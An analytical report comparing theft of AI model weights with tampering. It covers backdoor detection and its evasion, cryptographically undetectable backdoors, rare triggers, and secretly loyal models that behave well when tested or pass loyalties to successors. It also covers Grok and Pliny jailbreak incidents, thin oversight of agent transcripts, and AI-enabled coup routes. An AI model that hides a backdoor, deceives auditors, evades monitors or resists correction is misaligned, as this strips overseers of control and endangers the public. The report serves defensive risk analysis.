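The US government's TrojAI programme has had mixed results in detecting tampering. Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities without running the model. It is fast, and it worked best on small models when analysts had clean ones for comparison, but it was much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It was arguably the programme's most successful approach, though it takes a lot of computing power. Reese and colleagues consider detecting tampering in language models an unsolved problem because there are too many possible inputs to search.

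AI auditors have since made weight analysis more practical, at least on small models. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, planted a backdoor in Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model. The backdoor made the model write code that sent web requests to the wrong address. A script compared the weights before and after fine-tuning and produced a one-page summary of the words the change affected most. GPT-6 Astra read the summary and a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models, correctly described the change in all 40, and wrongly flagged 7 of 320 clean ones (2.2%).

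The method was much worse at finding backdoors it had not been designed for. Astra flagged 2 of the 16 models with harmful changes that another AI model had proposed, and none of the 12 whose backdoor altered one character of the address. It also missed all 48 backdoors in LoRA adapters, small add-ons that modify a model without retraining all of it. Bulut did not test the method against an attacker who knew about it.

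A simpler test worked better than the weight summary. Bulut ran the original and fine-tuned models on six ordinary tasks, without the trigger, and listed the words that fine-tuning had made more likely. With this list, Astra flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 adapters. The backdoor had slightly changed the model's behaviour even without the trigger.

Having a trusted original may therefore matter more than having the weights. In an earlier pilot that Bulut describes, an AI auditor compared 17 pairs of models, each with one clean and one backdoored model, and picked out the backdoored one every time. When it judged the models one at a time, it flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored models. A company that buys a fine-tuned version of a model it already trusts can make this comparison, but a frontier developer worried about its own pre-training data has no clean version to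 compare against.

Access to the training data can partly make up for this. Bulut cites an experiment in which an auditing agent could read the fine-tuning data and query both the original and fine-tuned models. The agent caught malicious fine-tuning in 56.2% of audits at a 1% false-alarm rate.

An attacker who knows the test can also train the model to evade it. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) introduced a test that recovers part of a trigger phrase directly from the weights, and it worked on all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. Khilar then added a training penalty that applied whenever the trigger became too easy to detect with this test. The test failed on all eight resulting models, while the backdoor still worked every time and performance on ordinary inputs did not decline. The trigger had left traces in the weights, but other words now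 scored higher on the test.

### What the undetectability theorem proves

Better tools may not always solve this problem, because some backdoors are provably undetectable. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved two main results about classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories.

If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse), then for any training procedure, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient auditor can find just by querying the model. The trainer adds a check for a valid digital signature hidden in the input. Anyone with the secret key can produce such a signature and control the output, but nobody else can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored and original models differ.

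The stronger result covers auditors who have all the weights and the training data. It assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. It applies to a particular kind of network with one hidden layer, which classifies an input *x* by the sign of

*w*₁cos(2π(*g*₁·*x* + *b*₁)) + … + *w*ₘcos(2π(*g*ₘ·*x* + *b*ₘ)).

An honest trainer draws each *g* at random and then learns the *w*s from data. A malicious trainer draws the *g*s from a distribution that looks the same but hides a secret direction. Adding the secret key to an input flips the sign of every cosine, which flips the classification. No efficient algorithm can tell the two networks apart unless it can also solve the lattice problem.

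In this second case, the trainer tampers only with the random numbers. A customer could supply the data, receive proof that the trainer ran exactly the agreed program, and still get a backdoored model. Hashes of the data and code therefore cannot rule out this kind of backdoor either.

The theorem does not show that a large language model can carry a backdoor that is undetectable to someone with its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues call their second construction a proof of concept, partly because developers normally go on to train all of a network's weights, which might destroy the backdoor. The signature backdoor works with any classifier, but Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from someone who inspects the weights. Khilar cites later work that extends white-box undetectability to some image models and deeper networks, so the restriction to one hidden layer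 may not be fundamental.

The theorem is also less relevant to data poisoning. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If the model can learn to recognise the trigger from those examples, a defender can learn to recognise it too by running the same training on a similar set. If the trigger is too hard to learn, the attack fails. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attack and the defender's reconstruction of the trigger both worked when the trigger was simple, and neither did better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

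Kaneko's defender starts with examples labelled by whether they trigger the backdoor, but usually nobody has such examples before an attack is discovered. The result is therefore more useful for analysing a known backdoor than for discovering one. Planting a provably secret backdoor seems to require control over the weights or the randomness of training, which an insider might have but someone posting text on the web does not.

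### The trade-off between breadth and secrecy

Attackers can hide a backdoor without cryptography by choosing a rare trigger. If a trigger appears in a fraction *p* of requests, the chance that it appears at least once in *n* random tests is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it appears once in a million requests, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of including it. A developer would need about three million tests for a 95% chance of including it, and would then have to notice the bad output.

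| How often the trigger appears | Chance of meeting it in 10,000 tests | Appearances in a billion real requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | More than 99.99% | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

The attacker wants the trigger to be common in real use but rare in tests. These aims conflict if the tests resemble real requests, but an attacker can exploit a difference between them. Banerjee and Aarne describe a backdoor that requires two triggers together, such as signs of an American codebase and the name of a particular company. If the triggers appeared independently, each in one request in 1,000, both would appear in one in a million. But in that company's own code they might appear together all the time, while the model developer's tests might never include the company's name.

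A long random password is even safer for the attacker, because testers will almost certainly never type it. But someone then has to get it into the model's input. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that a foreign intelligence service could have agents inside target companies add the password to the companies' code. This limits the attack to places the service can reach, and defenders might find any password it plants.

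A capable, secretly loyal model might largely avoid the trade-off by recognising when it is being tested. It could act on its secret loyalty often in real use but behave well for auditors, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. The formula would then greatly overstate the value of testing, because *p* would be far lower during tests than in use.

### How much a clean audit should reassure

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that its model is compromised. It runs an audit that detects 10% of compromised models, within the range that Lamerton and Roger found when the auditor knew the principal, and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. The audit finds nothing. The chance that the model is compromised is now

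(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 0.91%.

The developer has learned almost nothing from the absence of an alarm. An alarm would have been more informative, raising the chance of tampering to about 9%, but the model would still probably be clean.

| Audit | Detects | Wrongly flags | Chance of compromise after a clean result | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative weak audit | 10% | 1% | 0.91% | 9.2% |
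| Zeng and colleagues' detector | 91.4% | 9.7% | 0.10% | 8.7% |
| Bulut's weight summary | 85.1% | 2.2% | 0.15% | 28% |

The white-box audits look far more reassuring, but their rows apply only to the kinds of backdoor and model the researchers tested them on. If an attacker has trained the model to pass the audit, the detection rate could be close to zero, and a clean result would then be almost no evidence that the model has no backdoor. Repeating the audit would not help much, because it would probably miss the same backdoor each time.

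Even finding a real trigger does not prove that somebody tampered with the model, because the natural trojans that Reese and colleagues describe can behave like planted ones.

### Where defenders have an advantage

Banerjee is more hopeful than these results might suggest, and argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than harmful goals that arise by accident. One reason is that few people or organisations are plausible principals, so an auditor can test for loyalty to each of them. Banerjee estimates about 25 high-priority candidates, such as senior officials and the heads of AI companies, or 500 to 2,000 if technical insiders are included.

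A secret loyalty is harder to confirm than an ordinary backdoor, which takes one input with the right trigger. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that testers must try many situations and distinguish real favouritism from noise. Lamerton and Roger suggest about 20 automated audits for each combination of principal and activating circumstances. With 25 principals and 100 possible circumstances, that makes 50,000 audits, which a large developer might be able to run. With 2,000 principals, it makes four million. The list of circumstances may also omit the right one, especially if it is a password.

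Banerjee also expects an attacker to have an AI system do the difficult work of training in the loyalty. A human would have to give it clear instructions, so a developer could look for them in its staff's conversations with its AI systems. Searching them is probably easier than understanding everything a very capable AI does. But an attacker could divide the job into innocent-looking requests, write the crucial code by hand, or use a stolen model on unmonitored computers. A chief executive might also be able to exempt certain conversations from monitoring.

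Defenders who know how someone might instil a loyalty can also make their own loyal models, study the traces this leaves, and look for the same traces in other models. Banerjee presents this as possible but not as likely to work. The defenders have to guess the attacker's method, and Bulut's results suggest that even a small difference can matter a lot. Banerjee adds that attackers will want to check whether the loyalty took hold, so some test for it must exist. But that test may depend on a secret the defenders don't have, as it does in Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions.

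*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* suggests two more ways to detect a secret loyalty. A model that constantly watches for chances to help its principal has to weigh them even when it decides to do nothing, and white-box tools might detect that reasoning. With a password-triggered loyalty, there may be nothing to detect until someone enters the password. A loyal model that wants its successors to share its loyalty also has to interfere with their data, training or weights, so developers can concentrate their monitoring there. Other AI models will probably do much of that monitoring, and some of them may share the loyalty if it has already spread.

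## Who is harmed, and whether the harm can be undone

If someone stole a company's model, the company's customers would probably notice nothing, because the service would still give the same answers. The theft would endanger people who may never have used the model, such as victims of a cyberattack the thief carries out with its help. Tampering with a model mostly harms the people who use it and anyone who depends on their work.

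| Who | After a theft | After tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Users | The same model as before | Flawed code, slanted advice, or a model that fails when they need it |
| People who depend on users' work | No direct harm | Insecure software and badly informed decisions |
| The wider public | Misuse that nobody refuses or monitors | Harm mainly through the users, unless the change switches off safeguards |
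| The developer | Lost sales and a smaller lead | Lost trust, and the cost of finding and replacing the model |
| The developer's home country | Rival states with a comparable model | Government or military systems that may serve a rival |

How much a theft harms the public depends on how much harm the developer's safeguards were preventing. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A thief could remove those safeguards. But criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in cyberattacks without stealing weights, so only the additional harm that a stolen model makes possible should be counted as harm from the theft.

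### A coding agent with a hidden purpose

Banerjee and Aarne's most detailed scenario is set in late 2028, when AI writes about 95% of new code at top US technology companies. They think this is quite plausible because Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, reported that AI wrote all the code he contributed in December 2025.

In the scenario, Chinese operatives trick employees of a leading AI company into giving up their credentials. They study the company's data filters and flood public code repositories with poisoned examples that will pass them. The coding agent trained on this code works well until it detects signs of American software, such as the naming styles of federal contractors. It then adds subtle flaws, such as mistakes in rarely used parts of a login system.

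Within weeks of the agent's release, millions of engineers are using it, and banks, defence contractors and government agencies are running its code. Chinese intelligence agencies exploit flaws in the code to take control of financial, military and industrial systems. The developer discovers the problem after nine months. By then every system updated since the release is suspect, and the government and companies have to rewrite years of infrastructure because they cannot tell safe code from poisoned code.

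Banerjee calls this part of the scenario unrealistic, doubting that such a broad trigger would survive testing before release. The attackers also keep the number of flaws within the normal range for AI-written software, yet the affected organisations end up with more vulnerabilities than usual. Both can be true if the normal range is wide. Suppose clean coding models leave between 8 and 12 exploitable flaws in every million lines of code. A subverted model could leave 12 without attracting attention, but that is only 20% more than the midpoint of 10. The attackers would benefit more from knowing what kind of flaw to look for than from the extra flaws.

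The clean-up may also be easier than Banerjee and Aarne suppose. Software companies normally record every change to their code, so many could work out what the agent had written. Researchers could give the compromised agent and a clean one the same tasks, learn which flaws the compromised agent adds, and use other AI models to search the companies' code for those flaws. This would work poorly if nobody knew the trigger, and it would not remove intruders who had already used a flaw to get in and created another entrance.

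With a narrower trigger, such as a password that spies plant in their employers' code, the scenario looks more like ordinary espionage, though Banerjee and Aarne imagine it at tens to hundreds of Western companies and agencies. A backdoor would make the job safer for spies who already work in these places, because an unusual variable name is easier to explain than a deliberate security hole, and the flaws would appear later, in code that innocent colleagues had requested from a trusted tool. The flaws could keep appearing after the spy had left.

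A narrow trigger reduces the damage much more than it reduces the clean-up. Suppose the agent answers a billion requests a month and one request in a million contains the trigger. After nine months it has given nine billion answers, and 9,000 of them are compromised. Until investigators find the trigger, they have reason to suspect all nine billion.

Banerjee also describes a "viral" backdoor that could do broad damage after a single AI agent encounters its trigger. If millions of agents run on the same compromised model, that agent could pass the trigger to others in ordinary messages, and they could pass it on in turn. Banerjee offers this as a quick idea that needs more scrutiny. A trigger that spreads this way would be easier to notice, since it would appear in many messages.

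### What has happened in deployed models

People discussing tampering often cite incidents involving Grok and Pliny the Liberator's prompts, but none of these is a confirmed attack on a frontier model's weights.

On 14 May 2025 somebody changed the system prompt of the Grok chatbot on X. A system prompt contains the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. Grok began making claims about "white genocide" in South Africa, and Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that it stopped within a few hours. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI called the change unauthorised and said somebody had circumvented its review process for prompts. The company had given a similar explanation for an incident that February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes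 after racist responses* (2025).

If xAI's account is correct, this was tampering in the broad sense, because somebody made an unauthorised change to a system that served the model. The weights stayed the same, and xAI could undo the damage by restoring the old prompt. Banerjee and Aarne mention a more dangerous version, in which the altered prompt contains the password for a backdoor already in the weights. Every user's conversation would then include the password, even if testers had never typed it.

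In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 was consulting Elon Musk's views. This was probably not the result of tampering. Willison (2025) thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended it. According to an xAI explanation that Willison quotes, when users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it reasoned that an AI has none and, because xAI had made it, searched for what the company or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. Users could also see these searches, so the behaviour was not well hidden. xAI responded by changing the prompt. If it changed nothing else, the underlying tendency may still have been in the weights.

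The Pliny case is harder to classify because accounts differ on which model was affected and whether Pliny meant to affect it. The earliest detailed account, by Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) in *Poison in the Pipeline*, concerns DeepSeek R1. They reported that R1 dropped its safeguards, even without internet access, when a prompt told it to research what Pliny says about "liberating" AI models and then to liberate itself. They inferred that DeepSeek had trained R1 on Pliny's public code repository, which contained jailbreaks (prompts that bypass safeguards) for more than 25 models.

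The evidence for this is thin. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator cite no confirmation from DeepSeek, and their main argument is that the prompt worked. They do not describe trying it with another name in place of Pliny's, so it might have worked without that name. R1 could also have learned about Pliny from other websites.

Banerjee's claim about Grok 4 is about a different event. xAI released Grok 4 five months after Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator published their account, so both models' training data could have included Pliny's text.

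Banerjee and Aarne describe the DeepSeek case as a successful attack, but the account they cite never says that Pliny published the repository in order to poison R1. In The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, Pliny does claim to have "seeded" instructions on the internet months earlier for a third model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max. But Qwen found them through its search tool, so Vitaly Simonovich, a security researcher, classified the attack as indirect prompt injection. This means hiding instructions in material that a model reads while it works, which does not change the weights.

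The best-supported conclusion is that Pliny published jailbreaks openly, meant models to find at least some of them, and probably got some into a developer's training data. That would be data poisoning if Pliny intended it and an accident otherwise. Either way, the potential victims are much the same as after a theft, because a model without safeguards can help its user harm others. But DeepSeek had already released R1's weights publicly, so anyone with some expertise could have removed its safeguards anyway.

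### How far a tampered product can spread

The SolarWinds hack is a better guide to the harm a tampered product can do to its users, though the product was ordinary software. Later evidence suggests that the attack on customers was smaller, and the attack on SolarWinds itself longer, than the figures people often cite. Those figures come from Nevo, who told Rodriguez and Harris that 18,000 organisations received the backdoor, that the intruders exploited more than 200 of them, and that the intruders had about 14 months of undetected access.

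SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* explains that up to 18,000 customers downloaded the affected versions, but some never installed them and others ran them on servers without internet access. The company estimates that the intruders hacked fewer than 100 customers through the backdoor. Fox (2021), in *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies*, reported the US government's count of at least nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, which is about 0.6% of 18,000.

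The 14 months match the time from October 2019, when the intruders tested whether they could insert code, to December 2020, when the hack was discovered. But SolarWinds released the compromised updates only from March 2020, so customers were exposed for about nine months, the same as in the coding-agent scenario. The intruders had been inside SolarWinds since as early as January 2019, almost two years before the discovery, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), a review by the US government's audit office.

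The intruders spread their malware widely but attacked few of the systems it reached. The malware waited about two weeks after installation and then contacted a server for instructions, and people controlled each attack by hand. The intruders could therefore choose their victims after the product had spread. A backdoored model offers less control, because the attacker has to get the trigger into each victim's input. An AI agent that reads websites or email would make this easier, since the attacker could put the trigger on a web page or in a message.

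### Recovering from each attack

No one can take back stolen weights. The police might seize a thief's servers, but they could not prove that no other copy existed, and once somebody publishes the weights online there may be thousands of copies. The developer can only try to limit what the thief does with the model. For example, it could use its own copy to find software flaws that the thief might exploit, and help the software's owners fix them. This would do little against a biological weapon, because defences against one take longer to prepare.

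Newer models will overtake the stolen one, but Nevo thought a theft might still advance a competitor by years. The model's obsolescence does even less to protect the public from someone who needs to use it only once.

If a tampered model runs only on the developer's servers, it is easier to remove than a stolen copy, because the developer can replace the model for everyone at once. If customers have downloaded the weights, some will keep using the tampered version because they miss or ignore the warning.

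After the SolarWinds hack, federal agencies had to do more than remove the product. *Emergency Directive 21-01* (2020), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, initially required them to treat every machine that the software monitored as compromised. In January 2021, CISA (2021) let agencies upgrade to a version that the National Security Agency had found free of the known malicious code, provided they had no evidence of further intrusion and accepted the risk. The nine compromised agencies also needed independent reviews to be confident that the intruders had gone. In the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials* (2021), officials said that most had finished these reviews by mid-March and that the rest would finish by the end of the month, more than three months after the discovery.

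SolarWinds could build a new version of its software from its original source code, which was still clean. The developer of a poisoned model would lack this advantage, because the closest thing a model has to source code is its training data, which the attacker has corrupted.

The developer therefore has to find an earlier version that it can trust. This is simple after a model swap, because the approved file is still clean. If the poisoning happened during post-training, the developer can return to the base model and repeat post-training. Poisoning early in pre-training may affect every useful checkpoint, so the developer would have to choose between an older, weaker model and an expensive new training run. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping records of where data came from and how engineers changed it. These records would help investigators work out how far back to go.

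The developer also has to find the poisoned data before training again, or the new model may learn the same behaviour. Banerjee suggests running the whole training dataset through the compromised model and watching for misbehaviour, which could reveal the backdoor and its trigger. As a rule of thumb, processing a token takes about a third of the computation needed to train on it, so this might take a third as much computation as the original training run, or more if the model has to write long answers. The search should work better after an attack than before one, because investigators know what behaviour to look for. It could still miss an inductive backdoor, whose trigger need not appear in the data.

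Retraining the compromised model to behave better would be cheaper, but it might only hide the problem. Banerjee and Aarne note that such training can suppress obvious political bias while subtler patterns persist.

Even a perfect replacement for a tampered model does not repair what the old model produced. Code is easier to correct than advice, because it still exists and people can check it. If a biased model had led intelligence analysts to underestimate an adversary, the government would have to trace which reports relied on the model and which decisions relied on those reports. Some of the people involved might not remember that the idea came from an AI.

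Synthetic data from a compromised model could carry the problem into new models. Starting from a different base model should block ordinary subliminal learning, which works only between models that share a base. But *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes a variant that passes on attitudes towards targets such as Catholicism and the United Kingdom. It works across different families of models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3, even after researchers removed every mention of the target from the data. These attitudes are much simpler than a habit of writing insecure code. Still, a cautious developer would discard everything the compromised model had generated. That requires records of which model wrote each example, and other companies may have trained on the same model's output without keeping such records.

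### When each harm is larger

Tampering can be as permanent a harm as theft, even though a developer can withdraw or repair a tampered model, because the damage may already have happened by the time anyone discovers the tampering. If attackers use a backdoor to shut down a hospital's systems, for example, patients may die before the developer replaces the model. Theft is irreversible once the thief has a copy, but the thief may never do anything terrible with it, and a developer that notices quickly has some time to warn people.

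Theft is likely to do more harm when the model has dangerous abilities that open-weight models lack and the developer's safeguards work well. The number of users hardly matters, since an unreleased model could be the most damaging one to steal if a small group could use it to cause a pandemic. The harm is much smaller when an open-weight model can already do the same things, because the public was already exposed to the danger.

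Tampering is likely to do more harm when many people rely on the model for work they do not check. A model too weak to help with a weapon could still write the software for a bank or a power grid. The harm also grows the longer the tampering goes undiscovered, particularly if people build on the model's output. Tampering with an unreleased model can also be dangerous if the developer uses that model to write code or training data for its successors.

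Some tampering could be as harmful to the public as theft. An attacker with a backdoor that switches off a frontier model's safeguards could do much the same harm as a thief until the developer cut off access. A secretly loyal model that helped its principal take political power might be harder to stop, because the people with the authority to withdraw it could be the ones it served.

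## What each attack does to the distribution of power

Theft seems to spread power, because whoever steals a frontier model becomes one more holder of its abilities. Tampering that gives the model a secret loyalty seems to concentrate power instead. It adds no new holder, and it gives the principal, the person or group the model secretly serves, hidden influence over everyone who relies on the model.

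The contrast is only roughly right. A dictator may steal a model and use it to tighten control at home. A leader may also be able to seize power with AI that nobody has stolen or tampered with.

### The argument for AI-enabled coups

Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers to obey and officials to carry out orders, and those people can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in their Forethought paper that advanced AI could remove this check. They mean AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy. The models available when they wrote, in April 2025, were far from that level.

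Much of the danger they describe involves no tampering. A head of state could openly demand that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, or a company's leaders could keep its best model for themselves. Tampering matters most in a third route, which starts inside an AI company and has five steps.

| Step | What has to be true | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A company's leader replaces staff with obedient AI | AI can do nearly all the work of building AI, and will follow an order to plant a loyalty | People keep control of some stages, or the AI refuses such orders |
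| The AI makes the next model secretly loyal to the leader | The training works, and nobody finds out | Thorough audits and records of the training |
| Each model passes the loyalty to its successor | A model can shape its successor's training unnoticed | Independent monitoring, or a fresh start from clean data |
| The loyalty reaches military systems | Armed forces use the models to run or design their weapons | Several independent suppliers, and careful review of designs |
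| The loyal systems seize power | Enough force obeys the leader, and the rest stands aside | Off-switches in human hands, and weapons that answer to many commanders |

The last step may require less force than it seems. In the 2025 AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson suggested that a plotter who secretly controlled 10% of military AI systems might succeed if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. He drew on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that plotters win by convincing soldiers that everyone else has already accepted the new regime. A minority can therefore succeed even if most soldiers dislike the regime.

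Getting the loyalty into military systems looks harder. Davidson expects armed forces to use hundreds of specialised AI systems, and doubts that anyone can know in advance whether a general-purpose model could design them all to give its principal control. Contractors might spot the flaws, and armed forces already look for foreign interference. But the three researchers also point out that if one company were far ahead, its AI might design most of the weapons and reuse the same software, so a few hidden weaknesses would compromise most of them. Checks at purchase might also come too late, because loyal AI inside the company could already have prepared the weapons to pass.

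A plotter would also have to keep the secret for years. Davidson told AXRP that somebody might invent a new test five years later, run it on stored weights and discover the loyalty. The plotter would have to control or destroy every copy of the model and its training records. A president who demands openly loyal AI does not have this problem, which is one reason Davidson considers the company route technically harder.

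Having to pass the loyalty on to successor models makes success even less likely. If each model had a 90% chance of passing it on undetected, the loyalty would reach the fifth successor 59% of the time. At 70%, it would reach the fifth successor only 17% of the time. These figures are illustrative and assume that the chances are independent. They probably aren't, because a loyal model that had succeeded once would be more capable the next time. But each generation also adds another model that a later test could expose.

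The plotter might have reason to fear the AI too. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, argued that a leader who can make a model deceive auditors should worry that it is also deceiving the leader, and that even a 5% chance of this should deter someone with a comfortable life. Davidson replied that the leader could use private tests that the model had never learned to pass, and that companies may release models despite similar risks. But he conceded that a plotter would have to push AI into the armed forces faster than competitors, which someone worried about losing control of it would hesitate to do. That worry may deter cautious executives, but they are probably not the most likely to attempt a coup.

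Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10% and called the number "very made up". Davidson reasoned that a couple of the necessary steps might each have a 40% chance, which gives 16% before allowing for the other steps, then wondered whether the answer should be higher because either a company or a president could attempt a coup. The 10% is therefore not an estimate of the danger from tampering alone.

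A model with a secret loyalty could also shift power without a coup, for example by slanting the advice it gives officials. Banerjee and Aarne observe that news networks and social media platforms already impose editorial lines on their staff and users, and that AI could erase the remaining distinction between editorial standards and enforced loyalty. This kind of influence would be easier to gain than control of an army, and it could help a principal weaken the institutions that might later resist them.

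### When a secret loyalty could become catastrophic

Banerjee argues that a secretly loyal model can do catastrophic harm only if someone can train the loyalty in, the model can hide it, and the model is capable enough and well enough placed to act on it.

Training can have unintended effects, as it did with the Terminator model. Banerjee imagines an attacker who tries to make Claude subtly favour North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, but instead produces a model that supports authoritarian governments everywhere. Banerjee also cites an experiment in which models fine-tuned on insecure code began to say that AI should enslave humans, but doubts that this problem will stop attackers, because loyalties that researchers have planted on purpose have stayed within their intended bounds.

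But those loyalties were narrow, like those Lamerton and Roger trained into small models. Forethought's research agenda treats it as an open question whether current methods can produce a model that judges for itself when and how to serve its principal.

The loyalty also has to survive the rest of the developer's training. If an attacker adds it in the ninth month of a year-long run, three months of ordinary training could remove it. Banerjee thinks the attacker would have to teach the model to resist correction, perhaps by pretending to have changed. Adding the loyalty at the end would be easier, but developers keep training their models after release, so there may be no final stage. The first condition therefore holds for narrow loyalties in small models, but nobody has publicly shown that it holds for a broad loyalty in a frontier model.

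There is stronger evidence that a model can hide a loyalty, at least from routine tests. Black-box audits mostly missed the loyalties that Lamerton and Roger trained into models. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard alignment tests also failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned, such as "Hacker-Opus". A loyalty would be harder to hide from investigators who can search the training data or read the model's written reasoning as it works.

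Few people now look at what AI agents do inside the companies. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week on its most-used internal platform, or one or two in every thousand. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people read about 50. Human oversight is better than this fraction suggests, because people read the transcripts that several layers of AI have picked out as suspicious. But that helps only if the monitors do not share the loyalty.

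Banerjee thinks any one of three abilities could satisfy the third condition: automating AI research, persuading people better than any human can, or controlling robots and other physical systems. Banerjee expects automated research to come first and attackers to wait for it, because a loyal model could then pass its loyalty on without further help. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* describes in some detail how close automated research was in late 2026.

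| Part of AI research | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Writing code | AI writes over 90% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase |
| Carrying out whole tasks | AI leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February |
| Reviewing agents' activity | Mostly AI; people review less than 0.01% at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Choosing research directions | Mostly people |
| Approving training runs and releases | People |

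"Leads" means that AI completes most of a task from a broad request while people supervise and approve. Anthropic says that Claude does not work fully autonomously in any part of the research the company measured. But Claude's judgement is improving. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects, and Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

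A loyal model could pass its loyalty to its successor before AI development is fully automated. AI agents already generate and filter training data and supply some of the rewards used in post-training, and a human poisoner would use these same routes. Pistillo and colleagues worry mainly about accidental misalignment, and describe a "misalignment cycle" in which each generation of agents inherits the flaws of the agents that built it. A deliberate loyalty could spread in the same way, and a human principal could help by approving suspicious changes. But nobody has shown that a model can plant a complicated goal in its successor without leaving evidence in the data.

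The companies expect AI to build its successors without human involvement between 2027 and 2028. If they are right, the third condition could hold soon, and the main uncertainty would be whether anyone could train a broad loyalty into such a model and keep it hidden.

Evidence on persuasion is harder to interpret. Banerjee calls this threshold speculative. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent was covertly promoting. They do not say how often people would have chosen it without the promotion, so the figure could reflect powerful persuasion or a popular option.

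### How theft can concentrate power

A dictator who steals a model can retrain the copy to obey openly, then use it to run surveillance and replace officials who might object. Tampering would instead require a secret loyalty that gets past auditors and survives another company's training. In this respect, theft is the simpler way to build an obedient AI workforce.

Davidson told AXRP that countries such as China and Russia are at very large risk of a ruler using AI to remove the remaining checks on their power, because the ruler already has so much of it. An American developer could refuse to sell its models to such governments, or sell only versions that refuse to help centralise power. Stealing the weights avoids both restrictions. Davidson thinks refusing to sell would only delay the danger, since China will eventually develop powerful AI and sell it to other autocracies. On that view,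 theft brings the danger forward by however long the thief would otherwise have waited.

Stolen weights could help plotters in a democracy too. The Forethought paper describes a hypothetical case in which officers hack an AI adviser that most of the armed forces rely on and have it tell everyone that a coup already has broad support. These officers have authorised access to powerful hacking tools, but a stolen model without safeguards might serve the same purpose.

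What a thief can do also depends on computing power. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working on research and engineering at any one time. A state might be able to run a workforce of that size, but a few plotters could not do so on servers they had rented or hidden. They would have to rely on tasks that a small number of copies could do, such as finding one critical flaw in a military network.

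The larger difference is whose institutions the attacker can control. A dictator can install a stolen model in their own police force, but has to attack a foreign army from outside. A model tampered with to be secretly loyal to the dictator could already be running in that army's systems. A secret loyalty could also give a private citizen, such as an AI executive, influence over a government in which they hold no office.

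Where power becomes concentrated also matters. Davidson expects American companies to compete to sell AI abroad as long as power in the United States remains divided, which would keep prices down for other countries. A dictator who controlled the leading country's AI could force the companies to charge extortionate prices, or use the technology to dominate other countries militarily. A successful coup in the leading country would therefore probably shift more power than a theft by a government that was already autocratic and behind in AI. But the theft may be much easier to carry out, so comparing outcomes alone does not settle which risk is greater.

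### Whether several holders keep one another in check

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that if many actors had equally powerful AI, they could stop any small group among them from taking over. This implies that a theft could occasionally make a coup less likely. For example, if one company had a monopoly on the best AI and a competitor stole its model, the first company's leader could no longer count on overwhelming everyone else.

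The researchers want developers to share most capabilities deliberately, with recipients such as employees, auditors and representatives of several political parties, and to monitor how people use the dangerous ones. Theft is a poor substitute because nobody has chosen the thief for trustworthiness or can monitor what they do. A secret theft also will not deter a leader contemplating a coup, because the leader will not know that anyone else has the model.

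Additional holders also help against some dangers more than others. If an AI adviser helps one party exploit a loophole in election law, the other party's adviser may find a way to close it. Hacking tools can help defenders find and fix flaws if they get the tools early enough. But a second group that can make a biological weapon does nothing to stop the first from using one. The researchers therefore favour sharing strategic advice widely, giving defenders a head start with hacking tools, and having several government bodies tightly control military research.

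Several holders may also race one another. The researchers accept that a single national project could reduce the pressure to race, invest more in safety and protect its weights better, but they think the added risk of a coup counts against it. Davidson later told AXRP that a very well-designed central project might be safer than the current situation, in which companies face few constraints, but that several well-regulated projects would be safer still.

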